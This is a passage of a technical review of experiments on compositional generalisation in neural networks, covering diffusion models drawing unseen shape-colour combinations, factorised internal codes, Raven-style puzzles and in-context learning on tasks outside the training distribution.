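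The score rises suddenly partly because the researchers rated each picture with three classifiers, one per property, and multiplied the three probabilities. Suppose the classifiers give 95 per cent to "triangle", 95 per cent to "small" and 10 per cent to "blue". The product is only 0.09, although the average is 0.67. If the probability for "blue" then rises to 90 per cent, the product becomes 0.81 and the average 0.93, a much smaller increase. The small blue triangle followed this pattern, as its colour stayed wrong until the last stage of training and kept the score low.

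Okawa and colleagues capture the effect in a small model. Suppose a task needs n separate abilities, and at each training step the learner has a probability p of acquiring any ability it still lacks. It never loses one. The probability that it has all n after t steps is

$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

With p = 0.05, the learner has a 40 per cent probability of having a given ability after ten steps, but only a 6 per cent probability of having all three in a set. After forty steps, these probabilities are 87 and 66 per cent. The probability of having all three therefore stays near zero for a while and then rises steeply. The number of steps needed grows more slowly than the number of abilities. To reach a probability of 90 per cent, the learner needs 45 steps for one ability, 66 for three and 79 for six. The team suggests that this mechanism may partly explain why large networks sometimes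 seem to gain an ability all at once.

The formula explains the jump better than the delay. If drawing in blue were one ability, independent of shape and size, the model should have gained it for every shape at once. But it took about twenty more epochs to colour the small triangle blue after it could do so for nearer combinations. Its use of blue must still have depended on shape or size, whereas the formula assumes that it does not. A score based only on requested pictures also cannot rule out that the model could already draw a small blue triangle, but that the tuple was not yet enough to make it do so.

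The team also varied the number of large blue circles in the training set from 0 to 300. About ten were enough for the model to start changing colours. It learned to change shapes only once the number of large red triangles had passed a threshold, and unseen combinations needed more examples than familiar ones. Okawa and colleagues find this encouraging for developers who filter harmful pictures out of training data, since the few that remain may be too rare to teach a model anything. It is a concern for anyone trying to withhold a concept, because about ten stray pictures may be enough for a model to start learning it.

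Which combinations are missing also matters. In another run, the training set held large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small blue triangles. It again covered four of the eight combinations and included every colour, shape and size. But now every small shape was a triangle, and when the researchers asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. Further training on large blue triangles didn't correct this. Adding small circles to the training overwrote what the model had learned about colour and shape.

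The researchers repeated the experiment with CelebA, a collection of celebrity portrait photographs, using gender, smiling and hair colour as the three properties, and the results were less consistent. The model generally learned nearer combinations before farther ones, but it mastered one unseen combination before the training combinations. The researchers attribute this to the larger number of women in the data.

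### New attributes and new drawing procedures

*Learning to Infer Generative Template Programs for Visual Concepts* (Jones, Chaudhuri and Ritchie, 2024) includes a test with three grades of novelty, the mildest of which is recombination. The paper's system takes five pictures of a concept and writes a partial program for drawing it. The fixed parts of the program record what the pictures have in common, and gaps mark where they may differ. For example, if some of the chairs pictured have legs and others have a pedestal, the program needs a gap for the base. The system draws further examples by filling the gaps in new ways.

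For the graded test, the researchers wrote 20 procedures that arrange coloured squares, circles and triangles into simple pictures of things such as cats and clocks. Each procedure has four variable attributes, and together the procedures yield 384 concepts. The researchers used 216 of these for training and validation and the other 168 for testing.

| Grade | What training lacked | Example |
|---|---|---|
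| Easy | The combination of attributes, though each attribute occurred | A chair seen from the side |
| Medium | One of the attributes | A crab with its arms stretched upwards |
| Hard | The whole drawing procedure | A bookshelf |

The paper reports that the system got worse as the concepts got harder, but stayed more consistent than the alternatives. It gives no separate score for each grade, so the size of the drop is unknown. The example pictures fit the reported pattern. The strongest general-purpose alternative, a network that assembles pictures from a learned set of codes, handled the chair reasonably well but began to produce nonsense as the concepts moved farther from its training data.

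Jones and colleagues do give figures for another kind of unseen concept, handwritten characters from alphabets absent from training. Twenty people compared sets of new characters from the two systems and preferred the program-writing system's in 94 per cent of their judgements. The figure was 64 per cent against a system designed specifically for handwriting.

The hard grade is easier than it sounds. Before the system saw any of the 216 concepts, the researchers trained it on random programs in the same drawing language, which already had commands for placing, scaling and colouring shapes and for repeating them symmetrically. A bookshelf is a new sequence of these commands, and the system sees five bookshelves before it has to draw one. But the system also needed a second phase of training, on the concepts themselves. Without it, the system's pictures covered the variety of real examples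 only 35 per cent as well as those of the full system.

Jones and colleagues also applied their method to three-dimensional furniture, with good results, but they didn't test whether anything learned from flat pictures carried over to solids. They wrote a second drawing language for the furniture and trained separate networks on it. Its basic command creates a box from three measurements, whereas the flat language only has commands for moving and scaling shapes in two directions. No program in the flat language can describe a solid, so the designers themselves made the step from two dimensions to three when they wrote the second language.

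### People and vision models judge Euclid's constructions

In *Geoclidean*, Hsu, Wu and Goodman (2022) tested recognition rather than drawing. They defined 37 concepts by the steps needed to construct them with a straightedge and compass. Seventeen come from definitions in the first book of Euclid's *Elements*, and the other twenty are arrangements of lines, circles and triangles that must touch or cross in particular ways. To draw an equilateral triangle, their program picks two points, joins them, and draws two invisible circles, each centred on one point and passing through the other. It places the third corner where the circles cross. The triangle's size and position vary at random, but its sides are always equal.

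For each concept, 30 people saw five examples with a made-up name, "wug", and then decided which of 15 further pictures were wugs. Five were wugs, and the other ten were near misses, which the researchers made by loosening the construction. For instance, a corner that should lie where two lines or circles cross might lie anywhere on one of them. Half of the near misses had more of these changes than the other half.

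The researchers gave the same test to four image classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, without training them on the task. They averaged a network's internal codes for the five examples, then accepted any test picture whose code was close enough to this average. They chose the cut-off that gave the best score across all tasks, which favours the networks. Since they scored each set of near misses against the same five true examples, guessing would give about 0.50.

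| | Codes from early layers | Codes from late layers |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| ResNet50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.55 | 0.70 |

People scored 0.91, even though the examples fit more than one rule. Five squares are also five rectangles, and nothing in the pictures indicates that equal sides matter, but people tended to choose the narrower rule the researchers intended. The Vision Transformer outscored them on a few arrangements, including one of four circles (0.95 to 0.85). The correlation between their scores was close to zero, so the tasks that were easy for people were no easier than others for the network.

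Some of the human lead may come from familiarity. Most adults know squares and right angles from school, but few have a name for a line that ends where two circles cross. The published scores average 0.94 for people and 0.67 for the Vision Transformer on Euclid's figures, and 0.88 and 0.73 on the arrangements. People still did much better than the model on the unfamiliar arrangements, so schooling can't account for the whole difference.

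The networks' low scores are also hard to interpret, because distance from an average is a crude way to get an answer from a network. A classifier trained on the same internal codes might have found information that this measure missed. Hsu and colleagues didn't control what the networks had seen. ImageNet's photographs show many manufactured objects, and nobody counted the circles in them. The experiment compares the preferences that people and networks bring to a new geometric concept, but it doesn't withhold any concept from either.

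### Missing combinations and missing parameters

Most of these experiments test recombination. The training data for the generators that produced new discs covered every size, position and proportion of red. The diffusion model was trained on both colours, and the code for the bookshelf used familiar drawing commands. The generators trained on images of exactly three objects are an exception because the number never varied in training, but the number of objects in their output only scattered around three.

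Okawa and colleagues withheld a parameter at one point, when the number of large blue circles was zero and every picture was red. The digit for colour was then 0 in every tuple, the same problem described earlier. Even a perfect learner could not have passed, since a 1 in that position might mean blue, green or striped. The number of dimensions is a better parameter to withhold in this respect, because a 3 where the learner has only seen a 2 at least suggests one more of something, provided that the learner treats the labels as numbers.

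An experimenter can estimate how much a test demands before running any model on it. *CURI* (Vedantam, Szlam and colleagues, 2021) proposed such a measure for tasks in which a model sees a few positive and negative examples of a concept like "all objects are blue and have the same size" and then classifies new scenes. The measure compares two ideal Bayesian learners. One can consider every concept that a fixed grammar of properties and logical words can express, and the other only the concepts used in training. The difference between their test scores is the "compositionality gap". A learner can do well by choosing from the training concepts when the gap is small, but has to combine known parts in new ways when it is large.

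However, the measure depends on the grammar. If the grammar has a term for the number of dimensions, the first learner can consider the sphere and the second cannot, so a test on spheres shows a gap. If the grammar describes only flat shapes, neither learner can consider the sphere, so both fail and the gap is zero even though the concept is completely new.

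## Whether models store a concept as separate parameters

A score on missing combinations measures a model's output, but the step from circle to sphere also depends on how the model stores what it has learned. If a network stores a circle's centre, radius and number of dimensions in separate parts of its internal activity, it could in principle change the number of dimensions and keep the rest. A network that stores many circle pictures and blends them on request has no separate number of dimensions to change. Researchers call an internal code factorised, or disentangled, if one can read and change each concept parameter independently of the others.

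A model's output is easier to observe than its internal codes, but may not be a reliable guide to them. Experiments with small image networks give reasons to doubt that a model needs a factorised representation to draw unseen combinations correctly, or that having one ensures it will.

### An ability that plain prompts missed

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) used a smaller version of Okawa's earlier experiment to follow a diffusion model's output and internal activity while it trained. The model saw 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles, with labels that gave the colour and size as numbers. They tested whether it could draw small blue circles, using classifiers to judge the colour and size of each drawing.

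The team wanted to know what determines the order in which a model learns colour and size. They defined the concept signal of a parameter as

$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

where z is the list of concept parameters and G is the process that turns the list into a picture. The signal measures how much the picture changes when one parameter changes slightly. For example, recolouring a disc with a radius of 5 pixels affects about 79 pixels, while enlarging the radius to 6 affects only about 35. But if the two colours are nearly the same shade, each of the 79 pixels changes very little, and size may have the stronger signal.

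Park and colleagues varied the contrast between red and blue and the difference between large and small. They counted the training steps the model needed to get the colour or size of the unseen class right 80 per cent of the time. The bigger the difference in the pictures, the sooner the model learned the corresponding parameter.

They then plotted each model's progress as a path, with colour accuracy on one axis and size accuracy on the other. Early in training, the path for the unseen class headed towards one of the familiar classes. When asked for small blue circles, the model drew small red ones if size had the stronger signal and large blue ones if colour did. (The paper numbers these two classes inconsistently, so this reading follows its equations.) Later the path turned sharply towards the correct corner, and a large imbalance between the signals delayed the turn.

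A simple formula reproduces the shape of these paths. It assumes that learning moves towards a target that itself shifts over time:

$$d(t) = \tilde z + (\hat z - \tilde z)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-\hat t)}}$$

Here z̃ is the familiar class that the model confuses with the unseen one, ẑ is the correct class, and t̂ is the time at which the model learns the weaker parameter. The fraction is close to 0 well before t̂, so the target is the wrong class, and close to 1 well after it, so the target is the correct class. The researchers set t̂ by hand, so the formula describes the turn but does not explain it.

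To find out what happened at the turn, they saved copies of the model during training and tried three ways of getting small blue circles from each copy. Plain prompts used the ordinary label. Overprompting exaggerated the colour in the label, for instance by changing its red, green and blue values from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. Latent intervention changed the model's internal activity by adding or subtracting the component for a concept such as blue.

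With plain prompts, some of the five runs reached almost 100 per cent accuracy after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. Both alternatives worked consistently from about 6,000 steps, when the path turned. The team also took the module that processes labels from a fully trained model and put it into copies saved earlier in training. Copies from about step 6,000 onward then produced the missing class. Apparently the network could already combine "small" with "blue" by that point, and the rest of training mostly taught it to connect the label to that ability.

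The gap was larger with photographs. Park and colleagues trained a model on celebrity portraits that included no women in hats. After two million steps, plain prompts for women in hats still produced women without hats, but latent interventions began to produce women in hats after about 500,000. Incomplete captions had a similar effect. When the researchers removed the word "red" from half the captions of red triangles, plain prompts for a blue triangle failed in three of five runs after 2,000 steps, while overprompting reached 100 per cent after about 1,000.

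Negative results are therefore hard to interpret. A model that fails when asked plainly may lack the ability, or the prompt may not trigger it. In Okawa's experiment, the small blue triangle could have appeared late partly because the prompts did not trigger an ability the model already had. A tester should try several ways of eliciting an ability before reporting that a model lacks it, and even then has shown only that those methods failed.

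The same interventions didn't work before the turn, which is evidence against the objection that they put the answer into the model. But the experimenter did choose which component to strengthen. Of the three tasks distinguished at the start, this is production on request, with a good deal of help. It provides little evidence about whether a model would propose the combination unasked.

### Correct drawings and the codes behind them

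Park's interventions changed colour without changing size, which is better evidence of a factorised representation than correct drawings are. Two studies of an even simpler task show that the internal code is hard to identify without such interventions, and the second study reversed the first one's conclusion.

Liang, Fiete and Liu (2024), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?*, trained diffusion models to draw one blurred spot, a Gaussian bump, at a requested position (x, y) in a 32×32-pixel image. If positions are whole numbers, a model that learns each position separately has 1,024 cases to learn, while one that learns x and y separately has 64.

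The researchers compressed the activity of one internal layer into three dimensions and watched its shape change as training went on. They found three phases:

| Phase | Internal code | Typical drawings |
|---|---|---|
| A | No visible structure | No spot, or spots in the wrong places |
| B | A roughly two-dimensional sheet, with positions in disorder | One spot in the wrong place |
| C | An ordered sheet on which neighbouring points stand for neighbouring positions | One spot in the right place |

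The researchers concluded that the model had learned x and y as a coupled pair, although the ordered sheet in phase C has a direction for each and so looks like a factorised representation. They tested this using training data with steps of 0.1 pixels in x and 1 pixel in y. A model that learned the two separately should have done better on x, where the data was finer. This model was generally more accurate on y, and how well its internal code indicated x rose and fell with how well it indicated y.

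A follow-up, *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), used a more direct test. A factorised code for position, with independent x and y axes at right angles, forms a flat sheet, but a coupled code can too, so shape can't distinguish them. The team therefore joined the left edge of the picture to the right edge and the top to the bottom, so that a spot leaving on one side came back on the other. The x positions then form one circle and the y positions another. A coupled code can store both circles as the surface of a doughnut, which fits into three dimensions, whereas a factorised code needs four because each circle has its own plane.

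The trained model's code resembled the four-dimensional version because it kept x and y in almost perpendicular parts of its activity. It used about seven dimensions in total, and the extra ones came from what the team calls hyper-factorisation. Different values of x were also nearly perpendicular to each other, as if 15 and 16 were slightly overlapping categories rather than neighbouring points on a scale.

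In another experiment, the researchers removed every training picture in which x or y lay between 13 and 19. When they requested an unseen x with a familiar y, the model got y right and x wrong. It could combine values it had seen but had trouble producing ones it hadn't. The pictures were crosses, each the sum of a vertical and a horizontal stripe, so the model could succeed by drawing each stripe independently. A spot is harder because it appears only where the stripes overlap.

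Hyper-factorisation would be a particular problem for the sphere. A network might store the number of dimensions separately from everything else but still treat "1" and "2" as unrelated categories, in which case nothing in that representation would help it reach "3".

### From factorised codes to wrong combinations

The opposite inference, from separate parameters to correct new combinations, had early support. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016), in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, used a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder turns a picture x into a code z and a decoder reverses the step. Training maximised

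$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises codes that differ from random noise with independent components, which in effect penalises storing information. With β = 0, this penalty disappears and the network can mix everything together. A larger β discourages the network from storing the same thing twice.

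The training set held 737,280 pictures of hearts, ovals and squares in different positions, sizes and rotations. The code had ten numbers. With β = 4, the network used one for horizontal position, one for vertical position, one for size and two for rotation. The other five carried no information. With β = 0, the properties were mixed across the code.

Higgins and colleagues then cut the training set to about 55 per cent of its size by withholding some combinations of properties, including all small squares. A simple classifier had to identify which property had changed between two pictures from their codes. It did well on the withheld combinations when β was 4 and much worse when β was 0. This shows that the encoder still registered size and position in unfamiliar combinations, but not that the decoder could draw a small square.

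The team also tested new shapes (mushrooms, rectangles and triangles). The encoder trained with β = 4 gave much better reconstructions than the one trained with β = 0, with average errors of 0.42 and 0.93 respectively. However, the decoder in this test had been trained on the new shapes, and the researchers used half of the new pictures to fit a linear map between the two codes. The old encoder only had to supply location, size and rotation. It usefully transferred these familiar parameters to unfamiliar shapes, but the test did not show the system producing a shape that neither the encoder nor the decoder had been trained on.

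Later results were less favourable. *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero and colleagues, 2021) found that factorised codes were not sufficient for harder kinds of generalisation, even when the researchers supplied perfectly factorised codes. A follow-up, *Lost in Latent Space* (2022), found that models with highly factorised codes succeeded when a single full combination was missing from training, such as one shape at one size, position and rotation. They failed when training excluded every case of a partial combination, such as one shape anywhere on the right side of the picture. Park's small blue circles belong to the harder type, because they were missing at every position.

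One explanation in *Lost in Latent Space* is that the encoder represents a new combination correctly, but the decoder confuses it with another. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, studied this kind of failure without an encoder. They gave a decoder x and y coordinates through separate input units and trained it to draw blurred spots everywhere except in a central square. Every x and every y still occurred in training, so only their combinations in the central square were new.

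The decoders largely failed. Given an input for a spot in the centre, they produced several spots, which the researchers traced to overlaid memorised pictures that shared its x or y. The decoders received a factorised representation but did not preserve it. Measurements of each layer showed that x and y became more entangled as the signal moved through the network.

Either of two changes helped. One was to redesign the decoder so that it first turned each coordinate into a grid the size of the picture, and to add penalties that forced these grids to have a simple structure. The other was to add pictures of single vertical and horizontal stripes to the training set. With stripes alone, the network drew crosses at unseen positions, but adding a few spots outside the test region taught it to keep only the intersection. For a picture N pixels wide, the number of training pictures needed for 90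 per cent accuracy grew roughly as N³ with spots alone, but only in proportion to N with stripes and a few spots. Liang and colleagues conclude that the parameters must remain separate in the space of the picture itself, but acknowledge that they tested this only on a toy task.

It is still an open question whether factorised codes, which store each parameter separately, help models generalise. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) notes that some studies find benefits in specific settings, while others find no necessary connection. According to *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026), Montero's group showed in 2024 that models with highly factorised codes still fail when the parameters interact. The number of dimensions interacts with a circle's other parameters more than most parameters do. Going from two dimensions to three adds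 a coordinate to the centre, so a code with two slots for the centre can't change only the number of dimensions.

### What having a parameter requires

If neither correct output nor a tidy code is enough to show that a network "has" a parameter, we need a clearer standard. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) derives one from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that concepts must apply to things in the world, combine as reusable parts and cause behaviour. The paper turns his conditions into four tests and applies them to five image networks.

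The pictures belonged to 18 classes with made-up names such as "dax". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and a clean or fuzzy outline. The table describes each test and gives a version of it for a circle's radius.

| Test | Requirement | Version for the radius | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The answer follows the visible features | Enlarging a circle changes the answer from "small" to "large" | About 98 per cent correct |
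| Token of type | The same detector works in every context | A detector trained on red circles also reads the radius of blue ones | About 75 per cent in the hardest setting |
| Modular | Erasing one feature leaves the others intact | Erasing the radius leaves the colour readable | Largely passed |
| Causal | Erasing a feature affects the decisions that depend on it | Without the radius, the network has to guess the size | All five networks failed |

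The failure on the causal test matters most when inferring how a network stores concepts from what it outputs. After the researchers erased a feature, their detectors could no longer find it, but the networks still named classes that differed in that feature far more accurately than chance. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network may store "oval" and "horizontal" separately, but also store "horizontal oval" as a single unit and use only that unit to pick a name. Such a network would pass many recognition tests without using its separate parameters.

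But the erasing tool may also be at fault. It removes information that lies along straight directions in the network's activity, and the reported results come from removing only one. When the researchers removed more, performance fell for every feature, including those they wanted to preserve. Lovering and Pavlick therefore consider the causal question unresolved and call for better tools.

### Parameters on curves

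Recent work on the geometry of internal codes strengthens that reservation. A network can store a parameter along a curve, which tools designed for straight lines may miss. In an early example, Higgins's autoencoder stored rotation as two numbers that behaved like the cosine and sine of the angle. This places the angles on a circle, so a full turn leads back to the start.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI systems, lists many more cases in *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026). In language models, days of the week and months of the year form loops. Goodfire also cites Modell and colleagues (2025), who found that years in history lie along a smooth curve, and Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who found a similar curve for the characters in a line of text.

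In its own demonstration, Goodfire trained a network to predict the next picture of a simulated car in a valley from the current state and a command to accelerate left or right. The network's internal codes for different car positions lay along a winding curve. When the researchers fitted a curve to these codes and moved the network's activity along it, the car in the predicted picture moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they instead moved the activity in a straight line between the codes for two positions, it passed through regions where the picture became garbled. Sometimes the line crossed another part of the curve, and the car jumped to the position represented there.

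The post argues for the company's own research programme, and its example of a car in a valley is much simpler than a large model. But the demonstration meets the causal requirement, because changing the code changed the position in the picture. It also shows how a tester could wrongly conclude that a network lacks a parameter. Both of Park's successful methods pushed the activity in a fixed direction, which happened to work for colour. The same push on a curved parameter might have produced nonsense, even if the network held that parameter.

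### A parameter that never varied

Every parameter that researchers found in these experiments had varied in training. Goodfire attributes the loop of months to this variation, since neighbouring months appear in similar contexts, which leaves a pattern in the text. If every training shape is flat, the number of dimensions doesn't vary and so leaves no such pattern.

Higgins and colleagues tested a similar situation by training an autoencoder on pictures of an "amoeba" with four arms, whose lengths changed in linked pairs. The pictures showed every arm at every length, but never a long third arm with a short fourth. The network used one number for each pair, plus a third number as a switch within one pair's range, and left the rest of its code empty. It did not need to store each arm's length separately, because the arms in a pair never varied independently. In a set of circles, the number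 of dimensions doesn't vary at all. Storing it would add to the penalty in the training formula without making any picture easier to rebuild, so a slot reserved for it would stay empty, like the five unused ones in the shapes experiment.

Concept signal leads to the same conclusion. By Park's definition, dimension could have a strong signal, because a shaded ball looks quite different from a flat disc. But the definition describes the process that could generate pictures, and a network learns only from the pictures in its training data. Those pictures all have the same dimension, so the gradient is again zero, this time for a parameter of the concept instead of a coordinate.

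Elicitation is also limited when a model has no component for a concept. Park's team could strengthen "blue" because the model had seen blue circles and had a component for them. A model trained only on flat shapes has no component for "three-dimensional" that an experimenter could add. Exaggerating a label that was always 2 in training doesn't solve this, because training never determined what changing that label does. Networks designed to apply one function to every coordinate are the exception.

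General image models, by contrast, are trained on photographs that contain near and far objects, so depth varies in their training data even if no caption mentions it. Park and colleagues cite studies that found an internal direction for depth in image diffusion models. An experimenter who finds such a direction in a model supposedly trained only on flat shapes should check the training data for leakage before concluding that the model reached the concept without examples of it.

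## Experiments that withhold tasks and rules

To get from a circle to a sphere, a learner has to apply a familiar rule, equal distance from a centre, to a new coordinate. Researchers have tested similar steps by leaving rules, tasks or methods out of training instead of colours or shapes. Their experiments range from visual puzzles to competition mathematics, so they help show whether the results from small image networks hold more widely.

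### Puzzles with a missing rule

In Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test from the 1930s, the test-taker sees a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing and chooses the picture that completes the pattern. For *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018), Barrett, Hill and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind wrote a program that generates such puzzles and used 1.2 million of them for training.

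Each rule in a puzzle combines a relation, a type of object and an attribute. The rule "progression, shape, size", for example, makes the shapes grow steadily along a row or column. Other relations are logical. Under XOR ("one or the other, but not both"), the third picture in a row has a shape in exactly the places where only one of the first two has one. The program can build 29 such rules, so the team could leave out any of them and know that no training puzzle used it.

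Their best network compared the pictures in pairs and gave each of eight candidate answers a score. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

| What training lacked | Correct on puzzles like those in training | Correct on withheld puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| No rules or values | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Every second value of size and colour | 79.0% | 64.4% |
| 40 of 400 pairings of rules | 63.9% | 41.9% |
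| 7 of the 29 rules | 63.4% | 19.0% |
| The upper half of the values of size and colour | 69.3% | 17.2% |
| All rules about the type of line | 59.5% | 14.4% |
| All rules about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% |

The test sets may differ in difficulty, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, the network clearly did fairly well on new pairings of familiar rules and no better than guessing on the colour of shapes, even though it had learned colour rules for lines and other rules for shapes. Barrett and colleagues say that a person who could apply XOR to the colours of lines could almost certainly do the same with shapes.

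The training puzzles may explain part of this failure. Attributes that no rule governed varied at random, as a distraction. In the last row of the table, the shapes' shade of grey varied throughout training but never affected the answer, so ignoring it was the right thing to learn. This explanation is speculative, but a later experiment with simple functions shows the same effect more clearly.

The team also trained the network to name the relation, object and attribute behind each puzzle. This raised its score to 76.9 per cent on ordinary puzzles and from 41.9 to 56.3 per cent on new pairings of rules. The network chose the right picture 86.8 per cent of the time when it named the relation correctly, and 32.1 per cent when it named the wrong one. The gap doesn't prove that identifying the relation led to the right answer, because an easy puzzle makes both tasks easier. The two figures are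 also consistent with the overall score on ordinary puzzles, so they probably apply to familiar rules. The extra training hardly helped with rules missing from the training data, as accuracy on the colour of shapes went from 12.5 to 13.0 per cent.

### Learning a task from examples in the prompt

Barrett's network could learn a rule only by changing its weights. Language models can also learn a task from examples in their input. If someone types "hot – cold, tall – short, early –", a model will probably continue with "late", even though its weights don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning and usually study it in transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

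In-context learning allows a different test, in which the experimenter trains a model on many tasks from a limited range and then gives it a prompt with examples of a task outside that range. This is easier than inferring a sphere from circles alone, because the prompt contains evidence about the new task.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, used tasks of the form

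$$y = w \cdot x + \epsilon$$

where x is a list of input numbers, w is a list of the same length that defines the task, and ε is random noise, which was zero in the main experiment. The dot means that one multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. If w = (0.6, 0.8), the input (1, 0) gives 0.6 and (0, 1) gives 0.8. From these two examples one can work out that (2, 1) gives 2.0. The experiments mostly used lists of ten numbers, for which ten noise-free examples are normally enough to determine w. The prompts contained 50.

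Every w had length 1, so each task was a point on a hypersphere, the ten-dimensional counterpart of a sphere's surface. The team chose one point as the pole and trained each of twelve transformers only on tasks within an angle φ of it, which form a cap. The angle went from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, with 90° giving a hemisphere and 180° the whole hypersphere. They tested each transformer on bands of tasks five degrees wide at increasing distances from the pole. Tasks in the farthest band are close to the pole's task with every sign reversed.

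When φ was below about 120°, the transformers did well on new tasks inside their cap and worse outside it. At about 120° and above, they did almost equally well everywhere. With noise of variance 0.25, the change came at about 135°. Changing the number of layers (two, three or ten) or the number of dimensions did not noticeably move the 120° threshold.

By a short calculation, a 120° cap covers 75 per cent of the surface of an ordinary sphere and 94 per cent of the ten-dimensional one. Full generalisation from that cap therefore meant handling the remaining 6 per cent of tasks, though these were also the least like the training tasks. Models showed some generalisation even when trained on a 45° cap, which covers less than 1 per cent of the ten-dimensional surface. They did better near the opposite pole than would be expected of a learner that can only choose tasks inside its cap.

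Specialising helps a model trained on a narrow cap make accurate predictions inside that cap. If φ = 15°, a model that ignores the examples and always uses the pole's w has an average squared error of at most 0.07 inside the cap, but an error of 4 on the task opposite the pole. The specialised transformers used both the examples and what the training tasks had in common. With short prompts, this made them more accurate inside their cap than least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function. Models trained on wide caps performed much like least squares.

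More surprisingly, the transformers generalised further than an ideal Bayesian learner whose prior matches the training cap. Such a learner gives tasks outside the cap probability zero, and no number of examples in the prompt can change that, so it can at best choose the nearest task inside the cap. The transformers could generalise further only because they had not learned the ideal solution for their training distribution. Their inductive bias favoured a more general method, and Goddard and colleagues leave open what prior would produce the same behaviour.

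Another 480 models differed in the number of distinct training tasks, from 4 to 2,048, and in the width of the cap. Models trained on few tasks memorised them and failed on new ones even inside the cap. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap handled new tasks inside the cap but not outside it. Good results over the whole hypersphere required both many tasks and a wide cap.

### Tasks confined to a subspace

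In Ord's terms, all of this is extrapolation. Even a narrow cap curves, so its tasks vary at least slightly in all ten dimensions. Circle data never leave their plane, and Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, studied tasks with a similar restriction. They drew w from a subspace, which is a flat part of a larger space that passes through the origin, like the plane z = 0. In most of their experiments, the full space had 20 dimensions and the training subspace had five. (The experiments added a tiny amount of variation in the other directions, which the theory lets shrink to zero.)

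The test tasks came from another five-dimensional subspace, tilted away from the training one by an angle θ. For a simplified transformer with one layer, the team proved that the average squared error approaches

$$r\sin^2\theta + \sigma^2$$

as the prompts get longer, where r is the number of dimensions of the subspace and σ² is the variance of the noise. With r = 5 and no noise, the error is 0 at 0°, 1.25 at 30°, 3.75 at 60° and 5 at 90°. An error of 5 is what a model would get by answering 0 every time. A small version of GPT-2, an early language model, made the same errors when trained from scratch on these tasks.

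The proof also shows that the trained model fails because it keeps only the part of w that lies in the training subspace. Suppose w has three entries and the third is 0 in every training task. If the prompt then gives examples from w = (0.6, 0, 0.8), the right answer for the input (1, 1, 1) is 1.4, but the model answers 0.6 because it drops the 0.8. More examples don't help, even though every example with a nonzero third entry in its input contains evidence that this entry matters.

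Kwon's inputs varied in all 20 directions, so the zero-gradient problem from the circle doesn't arise here. But 15 of those directions never affected the output, so training encouraged the model to ignore them, as with the colour of shapes in Barrett's puzzles.

Kwon and colleagues got a different result when they added a second subspace. They drew half the training tasks from one five-dimensional subspace and half from another at right angles to it, but never mixed the two within a task. The model then handled tasks that mixed them in any proportion. According to their theorem, if the training and test prompts each contain at least 100 examples, the error is less than 0.5 above the noise. A mixed task is a held-out combination because training covered both of its components separately, whereas a task tilted away from a single training subspace has a component that no training task contained.

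*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) reports the same contrast for nonlinear functions. A GPT-2 model trained only on multiples of cos πx got worse as the test functions included more of cos 2πx and cos 3πx. A model trained on multiples of each of the three functions, but not on mixtures of them, had low error on mixtures throughout the space they span.

But training tasks that span a space are not always enough, as Goddard's narrow caps show. In a 15° cap, the entry of w that points towards the pole is always at least 0.97, while the other nine are typically below 0.1. These tasks span all ten dimensions, but the models still failed on tasks far from the pole. Ord asked whether a few examples just off a line would help a learner much. These results suggest not, at least in this setting, where slight variation in a new direction was not enough and the training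 tasks had to vary widely.

### Mathematics problems of three kinds

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built matched sets of training and test problems from 40 templates in areas such as algebra, geometry and logic. They designed three kinds of test, based on Boden's types of creativity.

Exploratory tests are harder versions of the training problems. In one template, the task is to find the greatest common factor of two numbers, such as 3,450 and 24,380. Dividing the larger by the smaller leaves a remainder of 230, which divides 3,450 exactly, so the answer is 230. The harder problems have larger answers, but the same method solves them.

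For a compositional test, the model learns two skills separately and then has to combine them. After training on common factors of whole numbers and on roots of polynomials, it might have to find the greatest common factor of two polynomials:

$$x^5 + x^3 - x^2 - 1 = (x^2+1)(x^3-1)$$
$$x^4 - 3x^2 - 4 = (x^2+1)(x^2-4)$$

The answer is x² + 1. Doing the two trained tasks one after the other would not find it. One polynomial's only real root is 1 and the other's are 2 and −2, so comparing the roots would wrongly suggest that the polynomials have no common factor.

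Transformative tests look like the training problems but need a different method. In one training problem, the task is to count the five-letter words that can be formed from three c's, two a's and two t's. A solver can go through the six possible combinations of letters, count the arrangements of each and add them up to get 130. In the test, the task is to count the n-letter words when there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Going through the cases takes longer as n grows, so it is easier to count all 3ⁿ possible words and subtract the three that would need n copies of one letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

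The boundaries between these kinds of test are not always clear. The paper uses counting rectangles in a twelve-sided polygon as an example of an exploratory test in one place and a compositional test in another.

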